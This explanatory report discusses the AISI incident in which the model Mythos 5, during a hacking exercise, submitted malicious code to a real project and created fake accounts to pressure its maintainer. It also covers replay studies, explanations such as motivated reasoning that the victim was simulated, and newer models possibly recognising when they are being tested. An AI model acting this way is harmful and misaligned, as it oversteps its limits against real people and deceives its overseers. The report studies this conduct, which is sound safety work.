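The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The incident caused no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 9 of the 43 runs included unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations.

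AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

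With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it attacked just as often as before, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The ban prevented most of the attacks after information about the victim had prevented none. Similarly, a rule may restrain the boy with the cupboard when his brother's fear does not.

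Indifference would explain this pattern, but so would several other things:

- **Inattention.** Across the models that attacked in the replays, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs included any written reasoning about harm. A question about the maintainer draws attention to him, while a long task may not. This resembles Newman's theory that pursuing a goal keeps other people's pain out of view.
- **Motivated reasoning.** Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for example because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant. Many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that let the task continue, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but their evidence for this is indirect.
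- **Uneven training.** A model may learn to give good answers to direct questions without learning to act on them during a long task. Its answer would then be a poor guide to whatever determines its actions, much as R. M. Hare thought some people's moral words report only what others call wrong.
- **An impossible task.** Cyber Daily reports AISI's admission that it had set up the exercises incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also hadn't told them to avoid manipulating people, because it didn't think it needed to.

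These explanations can all be partly true. After investigating separate incidents, Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause in its training. In the replays, the model may also sometimes have treated its target as simulated because the replay really was a simulation, though Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this undermines their main findings.

They also tested eight models in 100 new simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not go through with an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the rest are Anthropic's.

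| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

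GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mainly because of practical obstacles, so this is little evidence of restraint. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated. It might behave differently if it took the results to be real.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are more encouraging, but those models also suspected much more often that they were being tested on their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have become more considerate, or they may have got better at recognising such tests.
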